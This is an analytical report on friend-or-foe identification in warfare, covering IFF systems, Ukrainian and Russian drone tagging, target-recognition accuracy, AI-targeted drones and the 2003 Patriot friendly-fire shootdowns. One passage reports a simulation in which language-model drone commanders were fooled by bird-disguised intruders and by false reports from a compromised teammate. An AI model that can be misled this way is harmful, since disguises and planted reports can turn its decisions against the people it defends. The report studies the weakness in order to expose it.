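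Position reporting is fairly recent for land forces. In 1993 American tanks had no compasses, because a magnetic compass does not work inside 60 tons of metal. The Office of Technology Assessment described networks, then in development, in which each tank would pass on its neighbours' positions as well as its own. Crews on either side of a ridge could then learn each other's positions through a third tank. The office thought that, to prevent friendly fire, the messages needed to travel only about twice the range of the vehicles' weapons.

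A gunner can use such a network to check a target. The tank's computer calculates the target's coordinates from the tank's position, the gun's direction and the laser-measured distance to the target, then checks whether the network shows a friend there. Even if it does, the target may still be an enemy, with the friend behind trees a few dozen metres away. A one-degree error in the gun's measured direction shifts the calculated point by 35 metres at a range of 2 kilometres.

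Delay usually causes bigger errors than that. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second and reporting once a minute may be 600 metres from its displayed position just before the next report arrives. If one report goes missing, the distance may grow to 1,200 metres. Software can reduce the error by assuming that the vehicle kept going in the same direction, but drivers turn, especially under fire. In the experiment by Bryant and Smith, a ten-second delay was enough to make people shoot far more friends.

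Reporting every five seconds would cut the error from 600 metres to 50, but it would require twelve times as many transmissions, which take up radio capacity and give the enemy more to detect. A display can at least show the age of each report, for example with a circle that grows until the next report arrives. For the vehicle above, the circle would cover more than a square kilometre after a minute.

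If jamming blocks the radio link, the reports stop. The robot at the bridge lost contact an hour before dawn, so its last report from the scouts could be an hour old when the six figures appear. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 5.4 kilometres in that time. The robot can still infer from the report that friendly troops on foot were close enough to have reached the bridge, which is a good reason not to treat the six as hostile merely because the map shows nobody there.

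False satellite signals do more damage than missing ones, because a unit usually detects that it has lost its position but will report a wrong position without detecting the error. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, reported that, according to Lithuania, Moscow used false signals, a technique known as spoofing, to steer Ukrainian drones onto allied soil. A drone misled this way would also appear in the wrong place on its own side's map if its position reports came from the same receiver. Ground stations that locate the drone by its radio signal can reveal the error, as can a second navigation system on board.

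The Office of Technology Assessment also described a last check that does not rely on an up-to-date map. Just before firing, the shooter broadcasts the target's coordinates and asks anyone at that spot to object. Both the message and the answer need encryption. Even a one-second delay is noticeable to a good tank crew, which can fire within six seconds of first seeing a target. An autonomous weapon could send such a message almost instantly, but it would have to allow for friends who cannot object because their radios are jammed.

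### Vehicles and soldiers on foot

IFF is easiest to use on aircraft. They fly in open sky, usually some distance apart, and a transponder is a small part of their cost. Ground vehicles can be obscured by hills or dust, and an army has many more of them to equip. They are also often close together, so a query aimed at one tank must not trigger replies from the ten around it.

The US Army tried to solve this with the Battlefield Combat Identification System, developed in response to the Gulf War. A gunner's sight sent a narrow beam of millimetre waves, which are very short radio waves, at the target, and a friendly vehicle sent back an encrypted reply. A laser would have been cheaper, because tanks already carried one for measuring distance, but dust and smoke, which are common wherever tanks are shooting, block lasers. Millimetre waves get through, but the equipment was difficult to fit to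 aircraft, so pilots of ground-attack planes could not have used it.

The Army originally set a limit of $100 million for about 1,500 vehicles, or $67,000 each, but the price rose to about $100,000 per vehicle. A single division received 1,200 sets from 1999, and production ended in 2003. The price was especially damaging because equipping half the vehicles gives much less than half the benefit. If half of all friendly vehicles carry a set and two of them meet at random, the chance that both are equipped is only one in four.

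Thermal panels have stayed in use because they are cheap. These flat panels are covered in tape that gives off little heat, so through a thermal sight they look like cold, dark patches on a warm vehicle. Coalition forces put them on nearly all their vehicles in the Iraq War. They need no power, keys or radio, and an autonomous system with a thermal camera can look for them just as a gunner can. However, a panel may be covered in mud or face the wrong way, and an enemy can copy it.

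Flashing infrared lights have a similar weakness, because an enemy with night-vision goggles can see them too. American troops in the Gulf War used battery-powered ones that were visible only through such goggles. This was safe enough in 1991, when few Iraqis had goggles, but anyone could already buy a pair by mail for about $1,000. Another light, which was ready to ship when the war ended, had a shroud that hid it from the ground but not from pilots, a precaution that made sense only because Iraq had no aircraft overhead.

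Soldiers on foot are even harder to equip, because there are so many of them, they already carry too much, and every device needs a battery. In the First World War, some wore mirrors on the backs of their coats so that friendly aircraft could spot them. In 1993 the US Army was still planning its first programmes for infantry alone, and its ideas included special fabrics and reflectors. In the meantime it relied on equipment in nearby vehicles to protect them, which would not help scouts who had taken the wrong road and were far from any vehicle.

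### Small drones

Small drones are cheap, numerous and hard to tell apart, and their own side often brings them down. In 2024, Lt. Col. Michael Pruden, a US Marine officer, said that 40 percent of the drones the Israeli military had knocked out in its recent operations were its own (DroneXL, 2024). In Ukraine, friendly jamming, air defences and interceptors once accounted for as many as 50 percent of downed drones, according to Odessa Journal's *'Aerorozvidka' and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*.

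Jamming causes some losses of friendly drones because it can affect every nearby drone that uses the jammed frequency, whereas a gunner who misidentifies a drone loses only one. In a Business Insider article, Baker describes Ukrainian units accidentally jamming their own reconnaissance drones, many of which use the same frequencies as Russian ones.

The volunteer organisation Aerorozvidka and the security company Cossack Labs developed Ukraine's identification system, UA DroneID, with government support. Trials along the whole front began in 2023, when crews were still coordinating many flights in chat groups. Nordot reported that the defence ministry signed an agreement with the developers in May 2024 to build the technology into Delta, the battlefield management system. All of Ukraine's defence forces have since adopted Delta, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All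 Defense Forces*.

The system combines position reports with something like IFF. A drone's telemetry passes through its ground station to Delta, where other units can see it. An interrogator can also query a drone directly, and a diagram from Cossack Labs shows the drone replying with its own tag. The crew of a jammer or an anti-aircraft gun can check whether a target is friendly before acting. Another Cossack Labs diagram shows direction-finding stations supplying a position if satellite navigation fails. Direct queries matter most for a machine that has lost its link and cannot consult Delta.

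Aerorozvidka says that friendly-fire cases fell by about 90 percent after the rollout. If friendly forces had caused 50 of every 100 losses, and losses to enemy action stayed the same, such a fall would leave 5 friendly-fire losses out of 55, or 9 percent. That would be an excellent result for a cheap electronic tag, but the 90 percent figure comes from a developer, and the report gives neither the period nor the number of flights. Crews may also have become better at coordinating for other reasons. More than 15 manufacturers had joined by the autumn of 2025 and dozens more were joining, so many drones were still flying without the tag.

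Some gaps in the shared system are deliberate. If an intelligence service keeps its flights out of the system to protect a secret, every unfamiliar drone becomes harder to judge, and some enemy drones escape. 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs* cites the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, who says that interceptor pilots often hesitate to attack an unfamiliar drone because it might belong to Ukraine's intelligence services and cost up to $300,000. It may instead be a Russian drone flying home. Civilian drones cause a similar problem, and Cossack Labs' *Cybersecurity for autonomous systems in contested environments* describes work on rules for letting them share the airspace over a country at war.

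Russia has chosen equipment closer to a traditional aircraft transponder. Rostec (2025), the state arms company, announced tests of a device for drones that existing Russian IFF stations can read from up to 100 kilometres away. It weighs less than 90 grams, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. The range is impressive, but test conditions are easier than those at the front. A year later, UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* relayed a Moscow Times report that Russian units were increasingly downing their own drones because nobody had told them about friendly flights. Some units reportedly then presented the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. The outlet has an obvious interest in publicising the story, but the incentive is plausible, and it would make official counts of friendly fire too low.

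### Being seen by friends and by enemies

Any signal that helps friends recognise a machine may also help an enemy find it. In September 2026, Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, issued a guide that tells troops to identify a drone as hostile or friendly before trying to defeat it. The guide also warns that a lit cigarette or discarded ration packaging can reveal a position (Nieberg, 2026, *Task force guide tells troops how to identify, react, hide from drones*). An enemy with the right receiver can notice a radio beacon far more easily than a cigarette.

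American pilots in Vietnam switched off their transponders when they entered enemy airspace because they feared that a query, even from their own side, would trigger a reply that revealed them. Their choice could be rational. Suppose that on a certain route a drone's own side shoots down 4 percent of flights and the enemy shoots down 6 percent. A beacon that cuts friendly-fire losses to 1 percent but raises losses to the enemy to 10 percent increases total losses from 10 to 11 percent, so the crew does better without it.

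When more crews switch off their identification signals, shooters either hold fire more often or hit more friendly forces. Commanders can make identification mandatory near their own guns and forbid it deeper in enemy territory, which is roughly the rule pilots worked out for themselves. An autonomous system can follow such a rule if it can determine its own position.

Designers can reduce the trade-off. A transponder that replies only to encrypted questions reveals much less than one that broadcasts constantly, and a narrow, weak beam reveals less than a strong signal sent in all directions. Designers can also spread the signal thinly over many frequencies, so that a receiver without the pattern picks up little more than noise. Each of these methods adds cost or complexity, which the small drones that most need a cheap tag are least able to accommodate.

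Some forces avoid identification signals altogether. Submarine crews depend on silence and would resist any device that replied to such signals, so navies give each submarine its own patrol area and treat any other submarine found there as hostile. This works as long as everyone knows the current boundaries and can navigate well enough to respect them. A commander could reserve a block of airspace for drones in the same way, but other friendly aircraft would have to stay out.

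Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that such drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Neither enemy nor friendly receivers can detect a drone without a radio. A cabled drone's operator can still report its position through the ground station, but an autonomous drone without a cable has to transmit or rely on others to recognise it.

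The robot at the bridge has to make a similar choice before it queries the six figures. A query may be the only quick way to confirm that they are the scouts, but if they are saboteurs with a suitable receiver, it would warn them that something is guarding the bridge. With nobody aboard, the robot can take that risk more readily than a tank crew could, unless revealing itself would also show the enemy where the column plans to cross.

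## Recognising friends by appearance and behaviour

A robot that gets no reply to a query, or cannot risk sending one, has to rely on its own sensors. This is non-cooperative recognition, and military engineers call the software that does it automatic target recognition. Unlike IFF, it can be used to recognise enemies and civilians as well as friends.

### From sensor to label

The thermal camera of the robot at the bridge produces a grid of numbers, one for the warmth of each point in view. Software turns the grid into a label in five steps:

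1. Detection picks out regions that differ from the background, here six warm patches on cold ground.
2. Feature extraction describes each patch by properties such as its outline and the way it moves. Engineers once chose these properties by hand. In a neural network, training sets them, by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network's answers match the labels people have given to example images.
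3. Classification compares the features with each category on the software's list.
4. Scoring gives each category a number, such as 0.9 for "person with rifle".
5. A threshold sets the lowest score the software will accept. Below it, the contact stays unknown.

A mistake in an early step affects all the later ones, so a seventh person whom the software failed to detect behind the parapet would get no label. The final score is also easy to misread, because a 0.9 for "person with rifle" refers only to type, while the firing rule described earlier requires the probability that the person is a friend.

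Even detection is hard in military conditions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of ready-made detectors on new footage from military and testing sites in France and Norway. The 3,316 frames contained 10,683 marked people and vehicles, some in snow or rain or partly hidden by trees. The best detector came close to an average precision of 30 percent. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds, how few false alarms it raises and how accurately it places its boxes, so it is not simply the share of objects found. The detectors were compact programs meant to run in real time, and larger versions did better, so the result is not the limit of what AI can do. But the task was also easy, because tanks and vans shared a single "vehicle" category and the detectors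 only had to tell vehicles from people.

### How overall accuracy hides errors on friends

Accuracy is usually calculated across all categories together, so it can hide frequent errors in a small category. The invented figures below describe a drone that classifies 1,000 vehicles behind enemy lines, where civilian vehicles are common and friendly ones are rare.

| True status | Labelled friendly | Labelled neutral | Labelled hostile | Total |
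|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 22 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| Neutral | 4 | 784 | 12 | 800 |
| Hostile | 4 | 6 | 150 | 160 |

The drone labels 956 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly (95.6 percent), but it labels 14 of the 40 friends (35 percent) as hostile. A program that labelled every vehicle neutral would be 80 percent accurate.

Classifiers tend to do badly on rare categories because training usually minimises the total number of errors, and a few dozen friends add little to that total. Developers can count each error on a friend several times during training, or require a higher score for the label "hostile". Suppose a higher threshold cuts friends labelled hostile from 14 to 7, but also cuts enemies correctly labelled from 150 to 120. Leaving civilians aside, the change is worthwhile if killing a friend is more than 30/7, or about 4.3, times as bad as stopping an enemy is good.

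None of the 2026 experiments described here measured this kind of error, because none required the software to tell friendly contacts from enemy ones.

### Why type is easier than allegiance

In *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy*, a review of technology for managing drones and air taxis, Zeng, Wang and Liang (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called identification. One is classification, such as telling a drone from a bird or one model of aircraft from another. The other is establishing which individual aircraft has been detected, which is the basis for telling authorised aircraft from unauthorised ones. For this second task they favour a cooperative method, a tag that works like an electronic number plate.

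A classifier learns whatever differences separate its labelled examples, and these may have nothing to do with what the label means. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) describes an experimental neural network and a conventional one that sorted military from civilian vehicles. Both misclassified a fire truck and a truck with a red cab. Some of the training pictures of military vehicles showed guns firing with a red flame, so the networks may have linked red with the military, although the dataset was too small to confirm this. Classifiers that separate friend from enemy carry the same risk. If most training pictures of enemy tanks came from one winter campaign, the classifier could treat snow as evidence of an enemy.

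Uniforms and markings are better evidence because armies design them to show allegiance. Suppose a camera detects an armband on 80 percent of friendly soldiers and on 2 percent of enemy soldiers, who wear copies. If friends and enemies are equally common, a soldier seen with the armband has a 98 percent chance of being a friend. If enemies copy it more widely and the camera detects it on 40 percent of them, that chance falls to 67 percent. A classifier that still uses the old figures will then greatly overestimate the chance that a wearer is a friend, even though it detects the armband as well as before.

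A camera has to be close enough to a person to make out a friendly armband. If it spreads 640 pixels across a 20-degree view, each pixel covers about 55 centimetres at a range of one kilometre. A person is then about three pixels tall, and an armband is much smaller than a pixel. At 100 metres, the person is over 30 pixels tall and a wide armband may cover two pixels. Even then, a thermal camera may miss the armband, because cloth of a different colour is often the same temperature as the sleeve beneath it.

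### Reading intent from movement

Movement can show what a contact is doing even when it is too far away to see its markings. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a program that infers an aircraft's type and intent from a few seconds of flight. The researchers had no public data, so they simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight types, including fighters, bombers, airliners and missiles. The program splits each flight into one-second pieces. Three classifiers estimate the type from speed, acceleration, turn rate, altitude and radar reflection, and the program combines their estimates with one another and with those from earlier seconds.

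The separate classifiers were right on 74 to 81 percent of the pieces. A standard way of merging them reached 85 percent, and the new method reached 88. When the classifiers cannot distinguish a bomber from an airliner, or a military helicopter from a civilian one, the new method can output "either". The researchers counted that output as correct whichever aircraft it was, so part of the improvement comes from leaving those cases undecided. An "either" is safer than a wrong answer, but a pilot deciding whether to shoot still needs to know which aircraft it is. The simulation also made bombers and airliners unnecessarily hard to tell apart by giving both speeds of 75 to 105 metres per second, less than half the cruising speed of real airliners.

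To judge intent, the program checks whether the aircraft is getting closer to the observer and pointing at it. If the aircraft is behind the observer, the program also checks whether both are flying in roughly the same direction. It labels a fighter that meets these conditions "hostile" and one that does not "suspicious". An airliner that meets them is also labelled "suspicious".

The program predicted intent with 93 percent accuracy, but the researchers had used the same rules to label the data. The figure therefore measures how well the program reproduces their definition of intent, not how well it predicts what a pilot will do. The program also has no input for allegiance, so it would classify a friendly fighter coming up from behind to rejoin its leader as hostile, then as suspicious once it had settled alongside.

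*DroneShield-AI* applies a similar approach to small drones. Bayizere (2026) simulated flight patterns such as deliveries, surveillance and attacks. A neural network recognised the pattern in 95 percent of cases, against 90 percent for a baseline that used eight simple statistics. A second network, built to recognise how groups of drones were coordinating, scored 98.5 percent, slightly below the 99.5 percent achieved with simple statistics. When Bayizere changed several conditions of the simulation at once, both networks fell to between 60 and 62 percent. Friendly drones also work in groups, so formation is weak evidence of allegiance unless the two sides fly differently.

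### Conditions missing from the training data

A classifier's measured accuracy applies to conditions like those of the test, and conditions in war are seldom like that. Driving images are far easier to collect than pictures of enemy armour, yet *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) points out that even large collections of them include few taken in bad weather.

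Extra training data helps only if it resembles the task. Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities, which improved detection from the air but made it worse from the ground. An army that chooses a detector by testing it in familiar scenes may also not get the best one for unfamiliar scenes. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared programs that detect landmines on the surface and found that their ranking changed between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Larger models did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones.

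Developers can fill some gaps in training data with artificial images. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes generating images of military vehicles in dust storms, fog, snow and mud. This is probably the cheapest way to cover conditions that developers can foresee. It helps less with improvised vehicles that they did not think to include.

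Partial views cause a different kind of error. A hedge may hide a vehicle's markings and leave visible only a type of turret that both armies use, or a parapet may hide a rifle. The software may still give a confident answer based on the parts it can detect.

Networks can give unfamiliar objects high scores partly because of how they calculate the scores. Most networks compute a raw number for each category, then convert these numbers into shares that add up to 100 percent. The conversion depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. If the numbers for "soldier", "farmer" and "animal" are 5, 2 and 1, "soldier" gets a share of 94 percent. If they are −3, −6 and −7, which suggests a poor match with all three, "soldier" still gets 94 percent.

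Developers can check whether identifications scored at 90 percent are correct nine times in ten, and rescale the scores if they are not. But a correction based on data from clear days may be wrong in fog. A separate test for objects unlike anything in the training data would help, because the system could then label such an object unknown even if it scored highly as a known type.

### Camouflage, decoys and imitation

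An opponent can also cause errors deliberately. Camouflage makes an object harder to detect, a decoy draws attention to something worthless, and imitation causes the software to misclassify a real object. Imitation is the most direct threat to identification, since an enemy that passes for a friend or a harmless object may get close unchallenged.

Machines can make mistakes that are hard to anticipate because no person would make them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration by a maker of military sensors. An executive said the company's algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but in the demonstration video it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. In an experiment from the same period, researchers got a program to identify an apple as an iPod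 by sticking a paper label on the apple.

Much newer models can still be misled by appearance. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) simulated four drones defending an area against intruders. In one set of trials, four intruders shared the airspace with a bird and two civilian drones. Language models used a picture of each contact and a text description of its position and speed to decide which contacts to pursue. The researchers compared a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a stronger one, GPT-6.1 Sol.

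The researchers tested the stronger model in two roles, as a single commander and as a separate adviser to each defender. With ordinary pictures, it lost no defenders in collisions with birds or civilian drones. Each team that used the cheap model lost 3 to 5 of its 20 defenders over five runs, nearly all to civilian drones. The researchers then replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from stuffed birds. Both models often treated these intruders as birds, and the stronger model's behaviour changed the most.

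| Stronger model's role | Measure | Ordinary pictures | Bird disguise | Disguise with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commander for the team | Decisions that left an intruder unpursued | 16% | 61% | 25% |
| | Intruders destroyed, of 20 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| One adviser per defender | Answers that dropped an intruder | 1% | 59% | 0% |
| | Intruders destroyed, of 20 | 20 | 4 | 14 |

The disguises were not very convincing. Two of the four photographs showed the bird drone in someone's hand, and another showed it on an office desk. Many intruders also flew faster than any bird or civilian drone could fly in the simulation. The models had the speed data, and four of the five teams were less likely to disregard a fast intruder than a slow one. But they still dropped or gave low priority to between 10 and 56 percent of the fast ones.

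The warning in the last column was a single sentence saying that some intruders might be disguised as birds. It largely restored the stronger model's performance but helped the cheap model much less, and the cheap model's commander still left 42 percent of intruders unpursued. The test probably overstates how well warnings work, because the sentence named the exact disguise, which a defender would not always know in advance. A general instruction to distrust birds might also send defenders after real ones.

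The percentages are rough because the simulation used only five starting arrangements, and reference photographs instead of images from a drone's own camera. It also paused while the models answered. The stronger model took a median of 5.7 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 20 metres per second to cover 114 metres. But the change is large enough that it is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that being good at recognising ordinary objects does little to protect a model against imitation. An intruder that resembled a friendly drone would exploit the same reliance on appearance.

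### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sensors so that one can make up for another's weakness. For example, a microphone can pick up the noise of a drone that an ordinary camera misses in the dark, or of one that sends no radio signals. If three sensors each miss 10 percent of drones for unrelated reasons, all three will miss the same drone only once in 1,000 times. But if each still misses 10 percent and half of those misses come from failures of a shared power supply, all three will miss about 5 percent of drones, or 50 times as many.

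DroneShield-AI, which uses a radio receiver, microphones and a camera, shows how hard it is to measure the benefit of combining sensors. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 96.1 percent for the combined system, but this figure comes from the original simulation-based evaluation. Bayizere later built the system, tested its parts and added the measured results to the paper.

| Part | Measured result | Limitation |
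|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver | Missed 13 of 1,776 drone samples; false alarms on 14 of 384 background samples | Only about 65% correct when naming one of four types |
| Microphones | 98.1% correct | Four simple statistics reached 93.3%, because drone and background sounds came from different collections |
| Camera | Average precision of 88%, by a more lenient measure than the strictest ones | Every test picture contained a drone, so false alarms are unmeasured |
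| All three combined | No accuracy figure | No recordings of the same events by all three sensors |

The radio result is very good for a test in which most samples contained a drone. If 1 sample in 100 contained one, 10,000 samples would produce about 99 correct detections and 361 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be real.

Bayizere also simulated combining the sensors, using confidence scores from the real ones. Bayizere measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed drones and false alarms. Combining the sensors raised F1 by 0.005 when their errors were independent and lowered it by 0.015 when the errors were strongly correlated. Both changes are small, and another way of combining the scores might do better, but the result contradicts the common assumption that an extra sensor can only help.

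The fusion software can be a shared point of failure for the detectors. In an early version of DroneShield-AI, all three detectors correctly reported that no drone was present, but the system produced a threat score of 0.68 because it treated their confidence that there was no drone as confidence that there was one. On the system's scale, 0.68 is "critical" and calls for an immediate response.

Several classifiers that use one sensor offer even less protection. The three in the study by Bhutia and colleagues all used the same flight measurements, so a badly wrong radar track would cause errors in all three. When the researchers tested the program with noisy data, its accuracy at identifying intent fell from 93 to 81 percent at a moderate noise level. However, they added noise to each measurement independently, whereas a faulty radar could distort several at once.

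Reports from other machines can spread an error in the same way. In some of the trials by Ullah and colleagues, one compromised defender gave its teammates a false position for an intruder. A commander using the weaker model accepted at least one such report in 55 of 60 runs, and intruders got through in 22 of them, compared with 15 of 60 runs without false reports. When the commander used the stronger model and faced the same kind of false reports, intruders got through in only 4 of 60 runs. A more capable model may therefore cope better with a false position, even though the stronger model was badly misled by a false picture.

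Combining thermal camera and microphone data would help the robot at the bridge identify the six figures only if either sensor picked up something that differs between the two sides, such as a marking or a spoken password.

### Drones that chose their own targets

Reports from Ukraine indicate that drones have already selected targets in combat, but give little evidence of how often the drones chose wrongly. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that it had an experimental AI targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Operators had first directed the drone towards a particular location, so several headlines overstated what it did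 alone by calling it "fully autonomous".

According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone hit a wall while trying to reach a petrol station, and its debris killed the three people. If that is right, the immediate cause of the deaths was a steering failure, which is little evidence of how accurate the recognition software was. Better recognition would not have made the choice of target any safer, since a petrol station looks much the same whether soldiers or civilians are using it.

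Investigators also found that the recognition software was unencrypted and still readable (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). An opponent who recovers such a drone may be able to learn what kinds of object it looks for. Capture therefore threatens recognition by appearance as well as IFF, and replacing a trained model may take longer than changing an IFF key.

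Ukraine may have used such drones earlier. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) summarises what the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about an experiment near Bakhmut roughly two years before. The drones lost contact with their operators after entering an assigned area, then searched for targets and attacked them unaided. The developers say destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were later found there, but the technology is not widely used.

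Finding Russian wreckage does not show that the drones could identify vehicles as Russian. If a commander chooses an area with no friendly troops or civilians in it, the software only needs to recognise a military vehicle, because any military vehicle there must be the enemy's. Submarine patrol areas use the same principle. The robot at the bridge cannot use this method, because its own column is due to arrive from the far bank.

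## Why identification failed in Iraq, the Red Sea and Kuwait

Well-equipped forces shot down six friendly jets over Iraq in 2003, the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026. In published findings on the first two cases, investigators identified faults in equipment, procedures, training and command, and fixing any one of several would probably have prevented the shot. The Kuwait case is still largely unexplained. People took part in all three, but software did most of the deciding in Iraq, so that case comes closest to a machine acting alone.

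### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Each battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no orders to defend against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

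Patriot batteries also shot down two allied jets, killing three crew members. In the first incident, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery fired. Hawley (2007) reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the operators had less than ten seconds to decide. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents at the request of the general commanding the Army's air-defence centre.

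After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could still track targets in automatic mode but could not fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. A radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer running the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there.

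In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

IFF should have identified both jets as friendly. Mode 4, the encrypted mode then in use, "performed very poorly", according to the Defense Science Board, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The failure may have attracted little notice at the time because missiles don't reply to IFF signals, so a crew would expect no reply from a jet that the software had labelled as a missile.

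Other radars might have exposed the mistake. American radar aircraft and warships were part of the same air defence, but the systems did not reliably share their data or identify when two radars were tracking the same object. The board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Even its closest link, to its own battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak.

The cause of the F/A-18's loss is still uncertain. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that the system had tracked something that was not there, and that the interceptor found the jet by accident. Software better at telling jets from missiles would have saved the F/A-18 if the first account is right, but might have made no difference if the second is. The later account is more detailed, but it is partly memoir. The Defense Science Board warned that there was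 often too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report remains secret.

### How very rare errors still cause deaths

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, and about 60 Patriot fire units were on the ground. The Defense Science Board argued that these units could therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error each time could lead to friendly fire.

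If each of the 60 units had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. Suppose, using invented rates, that the software mistakes a jet for a missile once in 100,000 observations, that IFF fails to identify the jet one time in 20, and that the crew catches half of the remaining errors. The software would then make about 25 mistakes during the war. IFF would correct all but 1.2 of them and the crew would stop half of those, leaving an average of 0.6 wrongful shots. The chance of at least one would be 46 percent, even though each safeguard seems reliable on its own.

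The average number of wrongful shots rises quickly when the other safeguards weaken:

| | Crew catches half the errors | Crew accepts every label |
|---|---|---|
| IFF fails 1 time in 20 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| IFF fails 1 time in 2 | 6 | 12 |

The software is right 99,999 times in 100,000 in all four cells, yet the force could expect anything from roughly one wrongful shot in every two such wars to a dozen in each.

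To have a 95 percent chance of getting through the same war without a wrongful shot, a force would need a combined error rate below about one in 48 million. Nobody could demonstrate that by testing, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 144 million consecutive observations without a mistake, nearly 60 times as many as in the war itself. Reducing the number of observations is much easier. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, and if these kept 90 percent of flights away from the batteries, the average in the first cell of the table would fall from 0.6 to 0.06.

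The calculation wrongly assumes that every observation is independent. One broken transponder can repeatedly fail to reply, and one source of interference can produce false tracks for hours. The argument also suggests the deaths were bad luck, which the evidence on Patriot's history does not support.

Hawley's figure of 18 percent is the share of American Patriot targets that were friendly, two out of 11. Measured against flights, two jets in 41,000 is one in 20,500. The 18 percent is so much higher because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 percent. Still, the higher figure is the relevant one for a crew deciding whether to fire at what the system shows as a missile. Under the firing rule described earlier, an 18 percent chance that the target is a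 friend means holding fire if killing a friend is more than 4.5 times as bad as stopping a missile is good. But 11 engagements are too few for a precise estimate, and are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 52 percent.

### Why crews trusted the software

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot could fire only after an operator approved, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot operated in lower airspace, where there were many friendly aircraft.

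Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and early studies he took part in concluded that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because it handled unusual situations badly. The Army at first told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, batteries had to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army judged the result a success. Anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft changed little. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, and the Army afterwards reduced its crews' experience and shortened their training. A specialist who later investigated the 2003 incidents told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

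Tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Engineers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. Patriot units instead had a culture of "trusting the system without question", as Hawley put it in 2007. Psychologists call the result automation bias, which means relying on an automatic system more than its record justifies.

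Given what they knew, the crews had reason to trust the software. A real anti-radiation missile would have destroyed their radar and might have killed them, the software was nearly always right, and nobody had told them when it was likely to be wrong. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, people relied on an imperfect identification aid about as much as they should once they knew its error rate. Patriot crews needed to know, more specifically, which kinds of friendly flight the software tended to misclassify as missiles.

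The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and left out judgement. It recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He argued that the crews had done what the Army taught them and that the causes lay in decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

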